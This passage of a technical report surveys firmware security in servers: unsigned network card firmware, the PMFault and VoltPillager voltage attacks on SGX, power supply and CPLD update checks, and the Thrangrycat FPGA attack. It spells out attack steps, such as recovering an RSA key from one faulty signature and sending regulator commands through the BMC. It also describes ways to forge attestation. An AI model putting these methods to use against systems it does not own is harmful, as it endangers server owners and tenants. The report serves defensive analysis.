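All the computers in the table are laptops. For servers, the study examined the Broadcom BCM5719, a network chip that several large manufacturers were using at the time. The chip did not check signatures on firmware the host sent it. Eclypsium loaded its own firmware into a card in a server whose BMC shared the card's network port. The card could then read the BMC's packets and pass them to malware on the host, or alter them in transit. An attacker could use this to suppress the alerts that a BMC sends to a logging server. The card could also open its own outside connections without the host or the BMC detecting them.

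The attack required enough control of the host to load the firmware, and the BMC part also required a shared port. In the demonstration, the attacker gained access to management traffic that the host could not reach. Eclypsium also said that an attacker could use the card's DMA to take over the whole server, but it based this on its earlier DMA research and did not describe it as part of the demonstration.

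These are findings about products on sale in 2020 or earlier. They do not describe the network cards in a current GPU server.

### Who should check the firmware

Qualcomm and Microsoft disagreed about who should verify the Wi-Fi adapter's firmware. Qualcomm, which supplied the chip and its driver, told Eclypsium that the chip was subordinate to the processor, so software on the processor should validate the firmware. Qualcomm had no plans to add signature checks to those chips. Microsoft answered that the device vendor should verify any firmware loaded into the device.

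Qualcomm's argument is reasonable for a chip that stores no firmware and receives it from the host at each start. The host already has the file and can easily check a signature. In 2020, Apple's software verified every file in a driver package, including firmware, each time before loading it. Windows and Linux verified the package only when someone installed it, so a later change to the file could go undetected. A check at each load would have stopped the modified file in Eclypsium's test.

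An attacker who controls the operating system can remove a host check. That attacker already controls the computer, so for many owners the extra damage from the Wi-Fi chip would be limited. This argument is much weaker when the owner of the data does not trust the operating system. Some processors set aside protected memory that the operating system should not be able to read. *FAARM* (2025) discusses an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali GPUs, which receive their microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file on the host. The attacker replaces the firmware while it is being loaded, and the microcontroller then copies data out of protected memory and changes the results of computations. No host check can prevent this if the attacker controls the host.

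Qualcomm's approach does not work for a card with its own flash memory, because the card starts from that flash without needing anything from the host. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the host's update tool checked the firmware for NVIDIA's older network cards and then wrote it directly to the flash, so any other program able to send the same commands could skip the check.

Microsoft's position has the advantage that a check inside the device covers every update route, including the host, the network and the BMC. But several companies can share the role of "the device vendor". Qualcomm made the Wi-Fi chip, the adapter carried the Killer brand, and Dell sold the laptop. Lenovo's reply about its touchpads shows that a computer maker may be unable to fix a supplier's chip. Microsoft could also have done more. When Eclypsium modified the firmware file, Windows stopped showing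 the icon that marks a signed driver, so it had detected a problem, but it still let the driver load the file.

Eclypsium concluded that devices must verify their own firmware, which is right for any card with its own flash. A host check at every load is still useful for chips that receive their firmware from the host, particularly those already in use that will never be able to verify it themselves.

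### Which network cards now check signatures

NVIDIA's network cards, from the ConnectX-4 onwards, can verify the signature on new firmware themselves before accepting it, and their firmware blocks the commands that would give direct access to the flash. A sample in NVIDIA's manual shows a card with this protection running firmware from 2017, so Eclypsium's findings did not apply to every network card even in 2020.

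This protection depends on the version of the card, however. If a card's security type still permits the older flash commands, the update tool can install an unsigned image. The update check also relies on the firmware already running, which holds the list of accepted keys, so it no longer protects the card once an attacker has replaced that firmware. A boot-time check by unchangeable code, which NVIDIA calls secure boot, closes this gap, but not every card has it. An NVIDIA list of ConnectX-6 Dx models mentions secure boot for only some cards. NVIDIA marks the ConnectX-7 board for its GB200 systems as having secure boot enabled.

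BlueField is NVIDIA's line of data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with a full computer on board. They take over networking, encryption and security work from the host. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, code in the chip's read-only memory checks a public key against a hash stored in fuses, then uses the key to verify the first piece of firmware. Each stage then verifies the next. This applies to devices with the status "GA Secured", which an owner can check with a command.

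That chain can still break at a later stage. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, presented at the CanSecWest conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed UEFI secure boot on the BlueField-3. They used the bypass to build the first known DPU bootkit, which is malware that runs before the operating system starts, and then launched a DMA attack from the DPU on the host server it was meant to protect. UEFI runs after the code in the chip's read-only memory, so the bypass does not mean that they defeated the check in that code.

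Intel's 800 Series, which includes the E810, has a hardware root of trust and accepts signed firmware updates, according to *Intel® Ethernet Products*, a page by the seller ASI. Intel lists secure boot and attestation over SPDM for its newer E835, though the supported SPDM version depends on the firmware.

Signed firmware also has bugs. In February 2026, Intel (2026) released fixes for flaws in 800 Series firmware, including one that could let software with full control of the host stop some E810 cards from working. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) passed on fixes for flaws in ConnectX and BlueField products. Intel describes only denial of service, which is much less serious than the takeover Duflot's team achieved. But that takeover also started from a bug in genuine firmware, so owners of cards with signed firmware still need to install updates.

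Broadcom's BCM5719 still accepted third-party firmware. *Adventures in Reverse Engineering Broadcom NIC Firmware* (Landau, December 2023) presented Project Ortega, an open-source replacement for Broadcom's code. Landau wanted to give owners control of their own servers, which a strict signature check would have prevented. Owner control and signature checks can coexist if owners can install their own keys. NVIDIA documents a procedure for customers to sign ConnectX firmware themselves.

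### Why old chips often stay unfixed

Manufacturers usually cannot add a reliable signature check to a chip designed without one. The check has to run before the rewritable firmware, and it needs a public key that an attacker cannot change. Both belong in read-only memory or fuses, which the factory sets when it makes the chip.

The maker could instead add a check to the update routine in the rewritable firmware. An attacker could bypass the check by writing to the flash directly or, if the chip still accepts old versions, by reinstalling the last release without it. Eclypsium therefore expected whole product lines to stay vulnerable for as long as people used them.

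Ordinary bugs are usually easier to repair. But Duflot and Perez point out in *Runtime firmware integrity verification* that nobody can patch a flaw before finding it, that firmware is harder to update than applications, and that code in read-only memory cannot change at all. A flaw in the first boot code, which is meant to check everything else, may therefore remain until someone replaces the chip.

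### After a reinstall or a change of tenant

Altered firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system, depending on where the device stores it. The Wi-Fi adapter in Eclypsium's study received its firmware from a file on the laptop's disk. Erasing the disk and installing a clean system removes the altered file, and the adapter gets the genuine firmware the next time it starts. A card that stores its firmware in its own flash or similar memory keeps the altered version, because an installer normally writes only to the disk. Some devices, such as the NetXtreme cards that Duflot and colleagues studied, can either load firmware from a memory chip on the card or receive it from the driver.

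The same reasoning applies when a cloud provider rents out a whole physical server, as many do with GPU servers. The tenant fully controls the operating system and may be able to run firmware update tools. When the tenant leaves, the provider erases the drives and installs a new system for the next customer. Any altered firmware that the network card accepted from the tenant would carry over if the provider did not restore or check it. This is an inference from how the cards store their firmware, since none of the experiments described above included a change of tenant. A tenant who rents only a virtual machine would normally have no access to the card's firmware and would first need an escape like the one Triulzi reported.

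Reinstalling the card's firmware between tenants may not remove an attacker's code. If the firmware already on the card handles the update, a malicious version can report success without overwriting itself. The provider needs either a way to write the flash that does not depend on that firmware, or a card whose read-only code prevents an altered image from starting.

NVIDIA gives providers some control over what a tenant can do to a network card. An NVIDIA manual (2026) describes a tool that stops the host from configuring its card, a restriction NVIDIA calls Zero Trust Mode. Without it, a tenant could change the card's settings even if the card accepts only signed firmware, because another tool in the same package changes settings without installing new firmware. NVIDIA's cards can also hold a list of forbidden firmware versions, which stops a tenant from installing an old signed version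 with a known flaw, but only if someone has added that version to the list.

A provider could also compare a card's signed measurements before and after each rental, which is possible with the ConnectX-7. The comparison would have to cover settings as well as code. It could miss code injected into working memory, as in the attack by Duflot's team, but cutting power to the card between tenants clears that memory. Restarting the operating system may not clear it, because a card that also serves the BMC can stay powered while the host is off.

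## Voltage regulators and power supplies

Cutting the power clears injected code from a network card's working memory, but a voltage regulator keeps its settings in permanent memory and reloads them when the power returns.

A regulator converts the voltage that reaches the board, often 12 volts, into the roughly 1 volt that a processor needs. It switches the supply on and off very quickly and smooths the output, which is roughly the input voltage multiplied by the fraction of time the supply is on. To get 1 volt from 12, the supply is on for about 8 percent of each cycle. A digital regulator continually compares the output with a target number in its memory and adjusts that fraction to match, so anyone who can change the number can change the voltage.

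An Intel processor changes its regulator's output voltage over a dedicated link called Serial Voltage Identification (SVID), requesting less voltage when idle and more under heavy load. In many servers, the BMC can also command the same regulator over PMBus, the management bus for power devices. Each device on the bus has an address, and a controller sends that address followed by a command number and data. The standard defines some commands and leaves others to each manufacturer. According to Texas Instruments, which makes regulators, PMBus commands can turn the output on or off, change its voltage, set its maximum voltage and delay its start.

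An ordinary PMBus message contains no proof of who sent it. The System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus® Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023) explains that since 2005 the standard has relied on the security of the controllers attached to the bus, which kept communication simple.

A regulator's settings matter as much as its code. Texas Instruments describes calibration commands that correct a current reading with a fixed gain and offset:

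reported current = gain × measured current + offset

If a regulator accepted a gain of 0.5, a processor drawing 200 amps would appear to draw 100. A hash of the regulator's program would stay the same, because only a stored number would have changed. The settings also take effect before measured boot begins, since a processor cannot run its first instruction until the regulator supplies power. The boot log therefore omits them unless another chip reads and reports them.

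### Why too little voltage gives wrong answers

A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, storage elements called flip-flops release their values into a network of logic gates. At the next tick, other flip-flops capture the results. The captured values are reliable only if

t_out + t_logic(V) + t_setup ≤ T

Here t_out is the time a flip-flop takes to release its value, t_logic(V) is the delay through the slowest path of gates at voltage V, t_setup is how long a result must hold steady before the next tick, and T is the time between ticks. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. In a common approximation, the gate delay is proportional to V / (V − V_t)^α, where V_t is the voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct and α is between 1 and 2. The delay therefore rises steeply as V approaches V_t, while T stays the same.

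At 2 gigahertz, T is 500 picoseconds. Suppose t_out and t_setup together take 70 picoseconds, which leaves 430 for the logic, and the slowest path through the multiplier normally takes 390. A voltage drop that slows the gates by 12 percent raises that delay to about 437. The flip-flops then capture a value before the multiplier has finished, and the program continues with a wrong number.

Short paths still finish in time, so the processor can multiply incorrectly while the rest of the machine appears to work. If the voltage falls further, more paths fail and the system crashes. An attacker who wants wrong results rather than a crash has to keep the voltage in the narrow range that causes errors without crashing the system.

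### PMFault

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, showed that an attacker could do this to a server using only software. Their main test machine had a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor. The attacker needed full administrator rights on the host's operating system, but not physical access or the BMC's password. Ransomware might gain such rights through another flaw, and a tenant who rents a whole server already has them.

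On this board, the regulator shared a general management bus with the processor, the BMC and other devices. Two jumpers (small removable connectors) could disconnect it from the bus, but Supermicro's manual did not mention them, and the board came with the regulator connected. A PMBus setting could override the voltage that the processor requested over SVID.

The researchers first sent commands from the processor itself, but the processor halted as soon as the regulator switched to the new setting. It recovered when a separate device restored the normal voltage. The attack therefore needed another chip to send the commands, and the researchers found three ways to use the BMC for this.

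| Route | What the attacker needs | Altered BMC firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| BMC update over the network | A BMC login | Yes |
| BMC update from the host | Administrator rights on the host | Yes |
| The BMC's message-forwarding function | Administrator rights on the host, or a BMC login | No |

The two update routes worked because the BMC did not require signed updates. Its update files had a checksum and some encrypted parts, but the researchers recovered the encryption key from the firmware. The forwarding function is part of IPMI, a widely used standard for managing servers, and passes messages to devices on the BMC's buses. An attacker who uses this function leaves the BMC's firmware unchanged, so even a signed measurement of the BMC would match its reference value.

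### Extracting a key from an SGX enclave

Chen and Oswald targeted Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program run part of its code in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system should not be able to read or change. They gradually lowered the voltage while a test program ran. With the processor at 2 gigahertz, multiplications began to give wrong results at 0.845 volts.

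They then attacked an enclave that was producing RSA signatures. An RSA private key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, software usually computes a signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combines the halves. Suppose a fault corrupts only the half modulo p. The faulty signature s′ is then wrong modulo p but still right modulo q. If m is the number being signed and e is the public exponent, q divides s′^e − m but p does not, so

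gcd(s′^e − m, N) = q

The greatest common divisor (gcd) is quick to compute, and knowing q gives p and the private key. A single suitable error is enough.

In 253 automated tests over 545 minutes, the researchers obtained 194 faulty results, 66 of which revealed the key. That is 26 percent of the tests, or about one key recovery every eight minutes. The key can be calculated only if the error affects just one half of the signature, which may explain why the other 128 faulty results did not reveal it.

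After Plundervolt and other earlier attacks that undervolted the processor through a voltage control inside it, Intel disabled that control and made SGX attestation report whether it was off. PMFault did not use the control, so this report would still be correct during the attack. SGX attestation did not cover the BMC's firmware, the jumpers or the other devices that could reach the regulator, so a customer could receive a valid attestation from an enclave while an attacker was corrupting its calculations.

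### Destroying processors with too much voltage

The specified range for this Xeon is 0.55 to 1.52 volts. Its regulator had no fixed limit near the upper figure, and the researchers could also turn off its protection against excess current. They raised the output to about 2.84 volts, 87 percent above the maximum, for about a millisecond. Exceeding the range twice permanently destroyed the processor within a few seconds. They destroyed a second processor of the same model in the same way, then stopped because of the cost and the waste.

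Two chips of one model are a small sample, but the repeat makes a coincidental failure unlikely. The researchers recommend regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware. Such a limit would prevent this damage but not the attack on SGX, because 0.845 volts is well inside the specified range. The timing inequality shows that whether this voltage is too low depends on the clock speed, which a fixed limit does not take into account.

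### Other boards and the vendors' responses

Chen and Oswald tried four more boards. They did not attempt to overvolt the two older Supermicro models, which a third party had lent them for remote testing.

| Board | Result |
|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF | Undervolted until the system crashed |
| Supermicro X11SSE-F | Undervolted until the system crashed |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Regulator switched off, which crashed the server |
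| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | No working route found |

The ASRock board's regulator came from a different manufacturer, and the researchers lacked the documents to set its voltage precisely. They could still switch it off. A remote restart afterward put the server into an endless boot loop, so someone had to cut and restore its power by hand.

Chen and Oswald told Intel and Supermicro about the problem in April 2022. Supermicro acknowledged it and said it was looking into fixes for its 11th-generation boards, all of which the researchers believe are affected. The 12th-generation board already had signed BMC updates and a filter on power commands, and its processor was not connected to the regulator. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on the effect on SGX.

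None of these experiments involved a GPU. The timing inequality also applies to GPUs, but the practical risk depends on which chips on a given board can reach the GPU's regulators. NVIDIA's parts list for the DGX H100 omits the regulators, so it does not show which chips can reach them.

Chen and Oswald point out that a PCIe card can also connect to the board's management bus, so a card with altered firmware could send the same commands as the BMC. On the X11SSL-CF, a jumper controls this connection and leaves it disconnected by default. On a board where the bus is connected, an attacker who has taken over a network card could change the processor's voltage without going through the BMC.

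### VoltPillager, the attack with physical access

Three years earlier, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), in *VoltPillager*, attacked SGX through the processor's link to its voltage regulator. They attached two wires to the SVID bus and sent false voltage requests from a small microcontroller board. The device cost about $30 to build. The attack worked because SVID messages, like ordinary PMBus messages, have no cryptographic authentication.

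Intel's fix for Plundervolt had no effect on this attack. The researchers recovered keys from mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, and from an unmodified sample enclave by Microsoft. They also found a kind of fault not seen in the earlier software attacks, in which a write to memory arrived slightly late.

Intel replied in May 2020 that SGX was not meant to resist attackers who open the case and tamper with the hardware. The researchers objected that many people relied on SGX for this protection. Microsoft, for instance, advertised it as a safeguard against insiders at its cloud service, whose staff can open the servers.

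VoltPillager requires a person to open and wire up each machine, whereas an attacker could repeat PMFault across many servers over a network. But signing the BMC's firmware or authenticating PMBus commands would not stop VoltPillager, because it uses neither the BMC nor PMBus.

### Replacing a regulator's settings or firmware

PMFault sent malicious commands to a regulator that was working as its manufacturer had designed it, and the ASRock board recovered after a power cycle. If an attacker instead replaced the regulator's stored settings, the new settings would load at every start. A stored voltage slightly below what the processor needs could cause occasional errors that look like those of a failing processor.

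Some regulators also run their own program. An attacker who replaced it could do more than one who only changed settings, because the new program could lower the voltage while reporting the normal value. PMFault is not evidence of such a replacement.

Miller explains in *Using the Security Features Inside the TPS546x24S Family of Step-Down Converters* that these Texas Instruments regulators leave the factory in an "open" state, in which any controller on the bus can change their settings and save them to permanent memory. The open state is useful during development, and the server's manufacturer can lock the chip before selling the machine, but a buyer cannot tell from a firmware inventory whether it did.

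The locks vary in strength. PMBus has a standard write-protect command, but Texas Instruments (2024) warns in the datasheet for its TPS546C25 that this command guards only against accidental changes. The regulators that Miller describes offer three stronger arrangements:

- The manufacturer can block writing for chosen groups of commands and protect that choice with a 16-bit passkey.
- It can make the block permanent, which Miller recommends for mass-produced systems whose protected settings will never need to change.
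- It can lock both the block and the passkey, so that nobody can remove either one over the bus.

A 16-bit passkey has only 65,535 usable values. Chen and Oswald considered a 16-bit passcode on Supermicro's regulator too weak because an attacker could try every value. Miller's regulators allow three wrong attempts per power cycle, so trying every value would take 21,845 power cycles, or about 76 days at one cycle every five minutes. The passkey for a later regulator, the TPS546E25, can be up to 32 bits long, according to Texas Instruments (2024). Miller advises giving each device its own passkey because a leaked shared passkey would unlock every server of the same model.

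The TPS546E25 can also return a two-byte checksum of its stored memory. An operator could use it to detect accidental corruption, but it is not sufficient for attestation. The regulator does not sign the checksum, and because it has only 65,536 possible values, an attacker could adjust a few unimportant settings until it matched the expected value.

### What newer PMBus revisions add

The PMBus working group began developing version 1.5 in 2021, before Chen and Oswald reported their PMFault attack. In response to the attack, the System Management Interface Forum said that the new version would let designers authenticate devices, restrict writes and, optionally, require cryptographic authentication of commands. Miller describes a companion document, the Secure Device Application Profile, that also provides for attestation. A regulator that follows the profile could prove its identity and refuse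 a voltage command from an unknown sender.

Authentication alone would not have stopped every version of PMFault. If the BMC holds the key that authenticates commands, an attacker running code on the BMC may be able to use it. The scheme protects best against other devices on the bus, such as a compromised PCIe card. Protecting against a compromised BMC still requires a limit enforced by the regulator.

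The status of version 1.5 is unclear. *Current Specifications*, an undated page on the PMBus website, lists version 1.4 as current. The page must be from October 2024 or later because of another document it lists, yet Texas Instruments was already describing the TPS546E25's passkey as a PMBus 1.5 command in July 2024. A chip can therefore support one feature of the new version without supporting attestation, so a buyer should ask about each feature separately.

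### What a power supply's firmware controls

A server's power supply converts mains electricity to direct current at a lower voltage, commonly 12 or 54 volts, which the regulators then reduce further. An electrical barrier separates the supply's primary side, which connects to the mains, from its secondary side, which connects to the server. Each side commonly has its own microcontroller, which accounts for two of the three firmware images in each of the DGX H100's Delta supplies.

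A power supply's firmware can turn off its output. Servers have spare supplies in case one fails, but the spares give little protection against a bad firmware image. The DGX H100 has six supplies of the same model, and one BMC updates them all, so an attacker who controls the BMC might be able to install the same altered firmware on every one.

In principle, altered firmware could also cause damage by raising the output voltage, stopping the fan or failing to respond to a short circuit. The result would depend on which protections the manufacturer built as fixed circuits and which it left to the firmware.

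The BMC gets its readings of a supply's voltage, temperature and power from the supply's own firmware. False readings could hide overheating or lead an operator to unknowingly overload a circuit. Some supplies also record each serious fault, and altered firmware could falsify these records and mislead investigators.

Altered firmware could also use a power supply to send data. Supplies in one server share the load, and the firmware could vary one supply's share slightly in a pattern that encodes the data. Someone measuring the current on that supply's mains feed could read the pattern, even though the server's total consumption barely changed. The supply would need a source of secrets to send, such as messages from a compromised BMC. This use and the others above are inferences from what the firmware controls, not experimental results.

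### The M-CRPS specification

The Open Compute Project has a common design for server power supplies, called M-CRPS. *Modular Hardware System* (Artman, Sellman and colleagues, 2022) sets out its requirements in a release candidate for version 1.0, with contributors from AMD, Dell, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The design allows up to four microcontrollers in a supply, and the BMC must be able to update all of them while the server runs.

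1. The BMC switches the supply to its boot loader, a small program that the server never updates.
2. The BMC sends the new firmware in blocks over PMBus.
3. The supply calculates a 16-bit checksum and compares it with the one in the file.
4. If they match, the supply starts the new firmware. If not, it stays in the boot loader, which can still run the fan, switch the output and provide basic protection.

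The checksum detects a damaged file but not a forged one, since anyone can calculate the right value. The specification's security section requires every microcontroller to accept changes only through "authenticated signed images", even when someone connects to its programming pins. However, the update diagram shows no signature check, and the file header has no signature field. The signature could be elsewhere in the image, but a buyer would need the manufacturer to explain where it is and which chip checks it.

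Old firmware is a weaker point. An image can carry a flag against installing earlier versions, but the specification lets the BMC ignore it.

The supply also loads a configuration file that sets its protection thresholds. In most output-protection fields, a zero makes the supply ignore the corresponding condition. If a value exceeds the supply's physical limits, the supply uses a safe default instead. The file can also contain executable code for tasks such as controlling the fan or responding to excess current. An attacker who could replace this file might not need to change the main firmware.

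M-CRPS requires the supply to measure its configuration as well as its code. When the supply starts, unchangeable boot code hashes the configuration file and each microcontroller's program separately, and the supply reports the results through SPDM over PMBus. The specification also allows an update to take effect without a power cycle, so a verifier would need to know whether the supply measures itself again afterward.

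A supply that meets all these requirements can still go unmeasured, because the specification says only that the BMC "may" attest its firmware.

These details come from the text of November 2022. The Open Compute Project's *Server/MHS* lists later versions, which may differ, up to a release candidate for 1.04 from February 2024. Manufacturers can buy components that support firmware attestation in power supplies. Microchip's *OCP Power Supply* presents a reference design with this feature, and Caliptra's developers aim to cover power supplies too. HPE sells M-CRPS supplies for its Gen12 servers and advertises "robust firmware security", but a buyer would still have to ask whether those servers collect the measurements.

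## CPLDs and PCIe retimers

A voltage regulator starts when another chip sends it an enable signal. In most servers that chip is a CPLD, which usually also controls when the processors come out of reset. The CPLD therefore runs before any root of trust powered by the regulators it enables.

### The CPLD's part in power-up

A large processor needs several voltages, and if they arrive in the wrong order, it can start in a faulty state or suffer damage. A CPLD is convenient for sequencing them because it is ready within milliseconds and has no operating system to load. A typical server starts as follows.

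1. Someone connects the mains, and the power supplies provide a small standby voltage. The CPLD copies its configuration from its own flash into its working circuits and holds the other chips in reset.
2. The CPLD enables the regulators for the BMC and any guard chips. Each regulator returns a "power good" signal when its output is steady, and the CPLD then releases those chips from reset.
3. The BMC starts. When an operator switches the server on, the BMC signals the CPLD to begin the main sequence.
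4. The CPLD enables the main regulators one at a time, waiting for each "power good" signal before it continues. If a signal fails to arrive, it switches the others off and records the fault.
5. Once the voltages and clocks are steady, the CPLD releases the processors from reset, and they fetch their first instruction. The PCIe devices come out of reset at about the same time.

The details vary by board. Raptor Computing Systems' *BMC Power* describes a mainboard on which a small FPGA does this job under the BMC's control. After a failed start, an operator can read the FPGA's fault registers through the BMC. Meta's data-centre network switches, like servers, contain a BMC and an ordinary processor. Under Meta's published requirements, the processor must stay off or in reset until the BMC's software releases it. In an example design, a CPLD passes the processor's reset signal to the switching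 chip's PCIe connection and can also reset the whole chip. If the switching chip overheats, a CPLD or FPGA must shut it down without help from software.

CPLDs also switch buses and debugging connections. In Meta's design, a CPLD usually switches the serial line between the BMC and the processor. On one non-server board, the CPLD routes JTAG, a standard port for testing and debugging chips (Chamanbaz, 2021). One of Intel's server CPLDs resets a management bus that has failed and then signals the BMC. NVIDIA's parts list does not make clear which of these lines the CPLDs in a DGX H100 control.

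### What an altered CPLD could do to the root of trust

A root of trust measures code that runs after it. By then the CPLD has already loaded its configuration, so the root of trust depends on a part it may never have measured. The damage a compromised CPLD could do depends on which lines the board's designers connected to it.

If the CPLD drives the reset line of a separate TPM chip, an altered CPLD could let malicious firmware start and then reset the TPM alone. This would return the TPM's registers to zero, which should happen only when the processor resets too. The firmware could then extend the registers with the hashes of the genuine boot blocks, producing the same values as a clean boot. The TPM would sign those values, and a forged event log would match them. This method would not work on a TPM built into the processor, because it has no separate reset line.

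On some boards the CPLD may instead control a switch between two flash chips. The CPLD could connect the chip with the genuine firmware while a guard chip reads and hashes it, then connect the chip with an altered copy before the processor starts. This attack would fail if the guard chip sits directly between the flash and the processor, because every read would pass through it.

A CPLD that routes JTAG could connect a processor's debugging port to another chip, such as a compromised BMC. An attacker could then change the processor's memory after boot without changing the boot measurements. Many processors let the manufacturer disable debugging permanently, which would prevent this attack.

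These scenarios are inferences from the lines a CPLD can control, and there appears to be no public demonstration of them on a production server. A CPLD is also much less useful to an attacker for stealing data than a network card. In Meta's switches, the CPLD connects to the processor over I2C, so it has no direct access to main memory.

### How a CPLD's configuration is updated and locked

OpenBMC's *CPLD Update Daemon* includes an example for a Lattice CPLD on Harma, a Meta server board. The BMC programs this chip over an I2C bus. The OpenBMC code for Lattice chips compares the chip name in the update file with the chip on the board, and it adds up the bytes of the configuration:

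checksum = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) mod 65,536

The code compares the sum with a number in the file. As with M-CRPS power supplies, this can reveal a damaged file but not a forged one. Swapping two bytes, for example, leaves the sum unchanged. This part of the code has no signature check. Another part of the BMC's software could check a signature first, but the CPLD would then rely on the BMC.

The version number the BMC reads is a 32-bit field called the user code. An engineer sets it separately from the logic, so an altered configuration can keep the old number. Two genuine configurations can also share a number. Intel released version 3.4 for one server board in two forms, one that acts as a root of trust and one that does not. The checksums in the release notes differ, but both files have the user code C4700034. An operator who compared only that code could not tell whether the board had a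 root of trust in its CPLD.

A CPLD with a stored public key can check signatures itself. Comments in the OpenBMC code list flash areas in Lattice's MachXO3D chips that hold two configurations, a public key, an encryption key and security settings. The server's maker still has to program the key and turn on the check. The Harma example uses the MachXO3LF, a chip from another family, and the code lists no such areas for it.

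Some CPLDs also have a permanent lock against rewriting. If the factory sets it, nobody can later fix a mistake in the configuration. NVIDIA issues updates for both CPLDs in the DGX H100's motherboard tray, so it cannot have locked them this way. A lock against reading is more common because it stops competitors from copying the design, but it can also stop the BMC or a guard chip from reading the configuration back to hash it.

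According to Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions*, the company signs its CPLD configurations, and the BMC checks the signature and a number used to block old versions. The server also holds backup CPLD images. Supermicro advertises remote attestation of "each component and firmware", but does not say whether this includes measuring the CPLD.

A signature check in the BMC covers only updates that go through the BMC. Meta requires two routes to the CPLD on its processor module, with the processor as the main route and the BMC as a backup. If only the BMC checked signatures, software with full control of the processor could write an unsigned configuration to the CPLD.

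Protection against CPLD downgrades can also depend on the BMC firmware version. According to Intel's *CPLD Release Notes*, an operator can replace CPLD version 5.1 with version 4.9 through the normal update process if the BMC runs release 2.92, but not if it runs 2.93d. An attacker who installed the older BMC firmware might therefore be able to restore an older CPLD configuration.

Vendor advisories from 2024 to 2026 that bear on CPLDs mostly concern the programs that write to them:

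- **Supermicro's BMC:** Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reports that researchers at the security firm Binarly bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January 2025 for its checks on BMC firmware. They also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, from January 2026, covers two more flaws of this kind, which an attacker with a privileged login could exploit over the network.
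- **Intel's update utility:** In February, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in some versions of its server update utility that could give an attacker higher privileges. Intel's instructions for the CPLD use the same utility.

Because Supermicro's BMC checks the CPLD's updates, a flaw in the BMC's own update process also puts the CPLD at risk. None of these advisories describes a flaw inside a CPLD, perhaps partly because few researchers have examined server CPLDs.

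### Thrangrycat

The closest documented attack was on a router. In 2019, Kataria, Housley and colleagues, in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, described how to bypass secure boot on Cisco's ASR 1001-X, a router with an Intel Xeon processor. The attack became known as Thrangrycat. Cisco had used an FPGA as the root of trust:

1. The FPGA loaded its configuration, called a bitstream, from a separate flash chip.
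2. It gave the processor its first code, which was stored as part of the bitstream.
3. It checked the next piece of firmware, the bootloader. If the check failed, the processor could still run for about 100 seconds before the FPGA reset it.

No chip checked the bitstream. The router's Linux system included a program for rewriting it, and neither that program nor its driver required a signature. An attacker needed full administrator rights on that system, but a separate flaw gave those rights to a remote user with a login, so the whole attack could run over a network.

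The FPGA contained tens of thousands of logic cells, so the researchers could not feasibly work out the logic of the entire bitstream. Instead, they looked for the pin that the FPGA had to use to reset the processor, since chips in its family have only 150 to 550 pins. For each pin, they generated one bitstream that set the pin high and another that set it low, then compared the two to see which bits controlled that pin. They then found the reset pin by trial and error.

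The researchers disabled the reset by changing 15 bytes and correcting seven 22-bit checksums. Cisco's driver would update only the second of two bitstream copies in the flash, so they took over the driver, erased the whole chip and wrote back an altered version. Their change also blocked later updates to the bitstream.

The attack prevented the FPGA from resetting the processor, without breaking any cryptography. The FPGA still checked the bootloader and detected that it was wrong. An attacker could also alter the bootloader to hide the warning.

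Cisco released some fixes and scheduled others for later in 2019. For several router models, the fix was a CPLD update. Ang Cui, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by SC Media that a complete fix would require replacing the chip. A router that an attacker had already altered might also reject the update.

Unlike Cisco's FPGA, a server CPLD usually stores its configuration in flash inside the chip, so an attacker has to go through the CPLD's programming interface, which the manufacturer may have locked. The CPLD also does not usually check firmware. On a DGX H100, for example, the ERoTs do that, although some Intel boards use one chip for both the CPLD's usual functions and firmware checking.

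This second difference limits what an attacker would gain. If an altered CPLD released a processor that an ERoT was holding in reset, the processor would run the bad firmware, but the ERoT could still report the firmware's true hash to a verifier. Cisco's router did not attest the bitstream after boot, so no similar report would have exposed the change.

The method could also work on a CPLD, because a CPLD too acts through a limited number of pins. Kataria and colleagues write that similar techniques could work on CPLDs and on other FPGAs that cannot authenticate their configuration. They also advise designers not to let an FPGA pin control a processor's reset. A server designer can hardly follow that advice for the CPLD, since controlling resets is one of its main functions.

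### How a retimer repeats a PCIe signal

A CPLD works beside the server's data links, but a retimer is part of them. PCIe signals weaken as they cross a circuit board, and the loss grows with speed. Patel and Ontiveros (2024), in *Astera Labs IPO*, give the permitted loss for PCIe 5.0 as 36 decibels from chip to chip. At that limit, the signal arrives with about one sixty-third of its original voltage:

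10^(−36/20) ≈ 1/63

The receiver must still make fewer than one error in 10¹² bits. A PCIe 5.0 lane carries 32 billion bits a second, so this allows about one error every 31 seconds. GPU servers have dense boards with long connections, which makes the limit hard to meet.

A retimer recovers the timing of the bits from the incoming signal, reads each bit as a 0 or a 1, and transmits a fresh copy with a clean clock, which keeps noise from the first half of the path out of the second. A simpler chip, called a redriver, amplifies the noise along with the signal.

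The two ends of a PCIe link go through link training before they exchange data. They send known patterns, agree on the number of lanes and the speed, and adjust the shape of their signals until the other side can read them reliably. Astera Labs' *Aries Smart Retimers for PCI-Express 4.0 and 5.0* (2019) describes retimers that take part in these adjustments with both ends but are invisible to the server's software. A retimer must therefore recognise and generate parts of the PCIe protocol.

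### How retimers load and update their firmware

Astera Labs sells an evaluation card on which the retimer loads from an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip, and a light shows when loading has finished (Astera Labs, 2025). The PCIe link forms after the power comes on and the PCIe reset signal ends. The retimer and its EEPROM have separate connectors for the management bus, so the EEPROM is reachable without going through the retimer.

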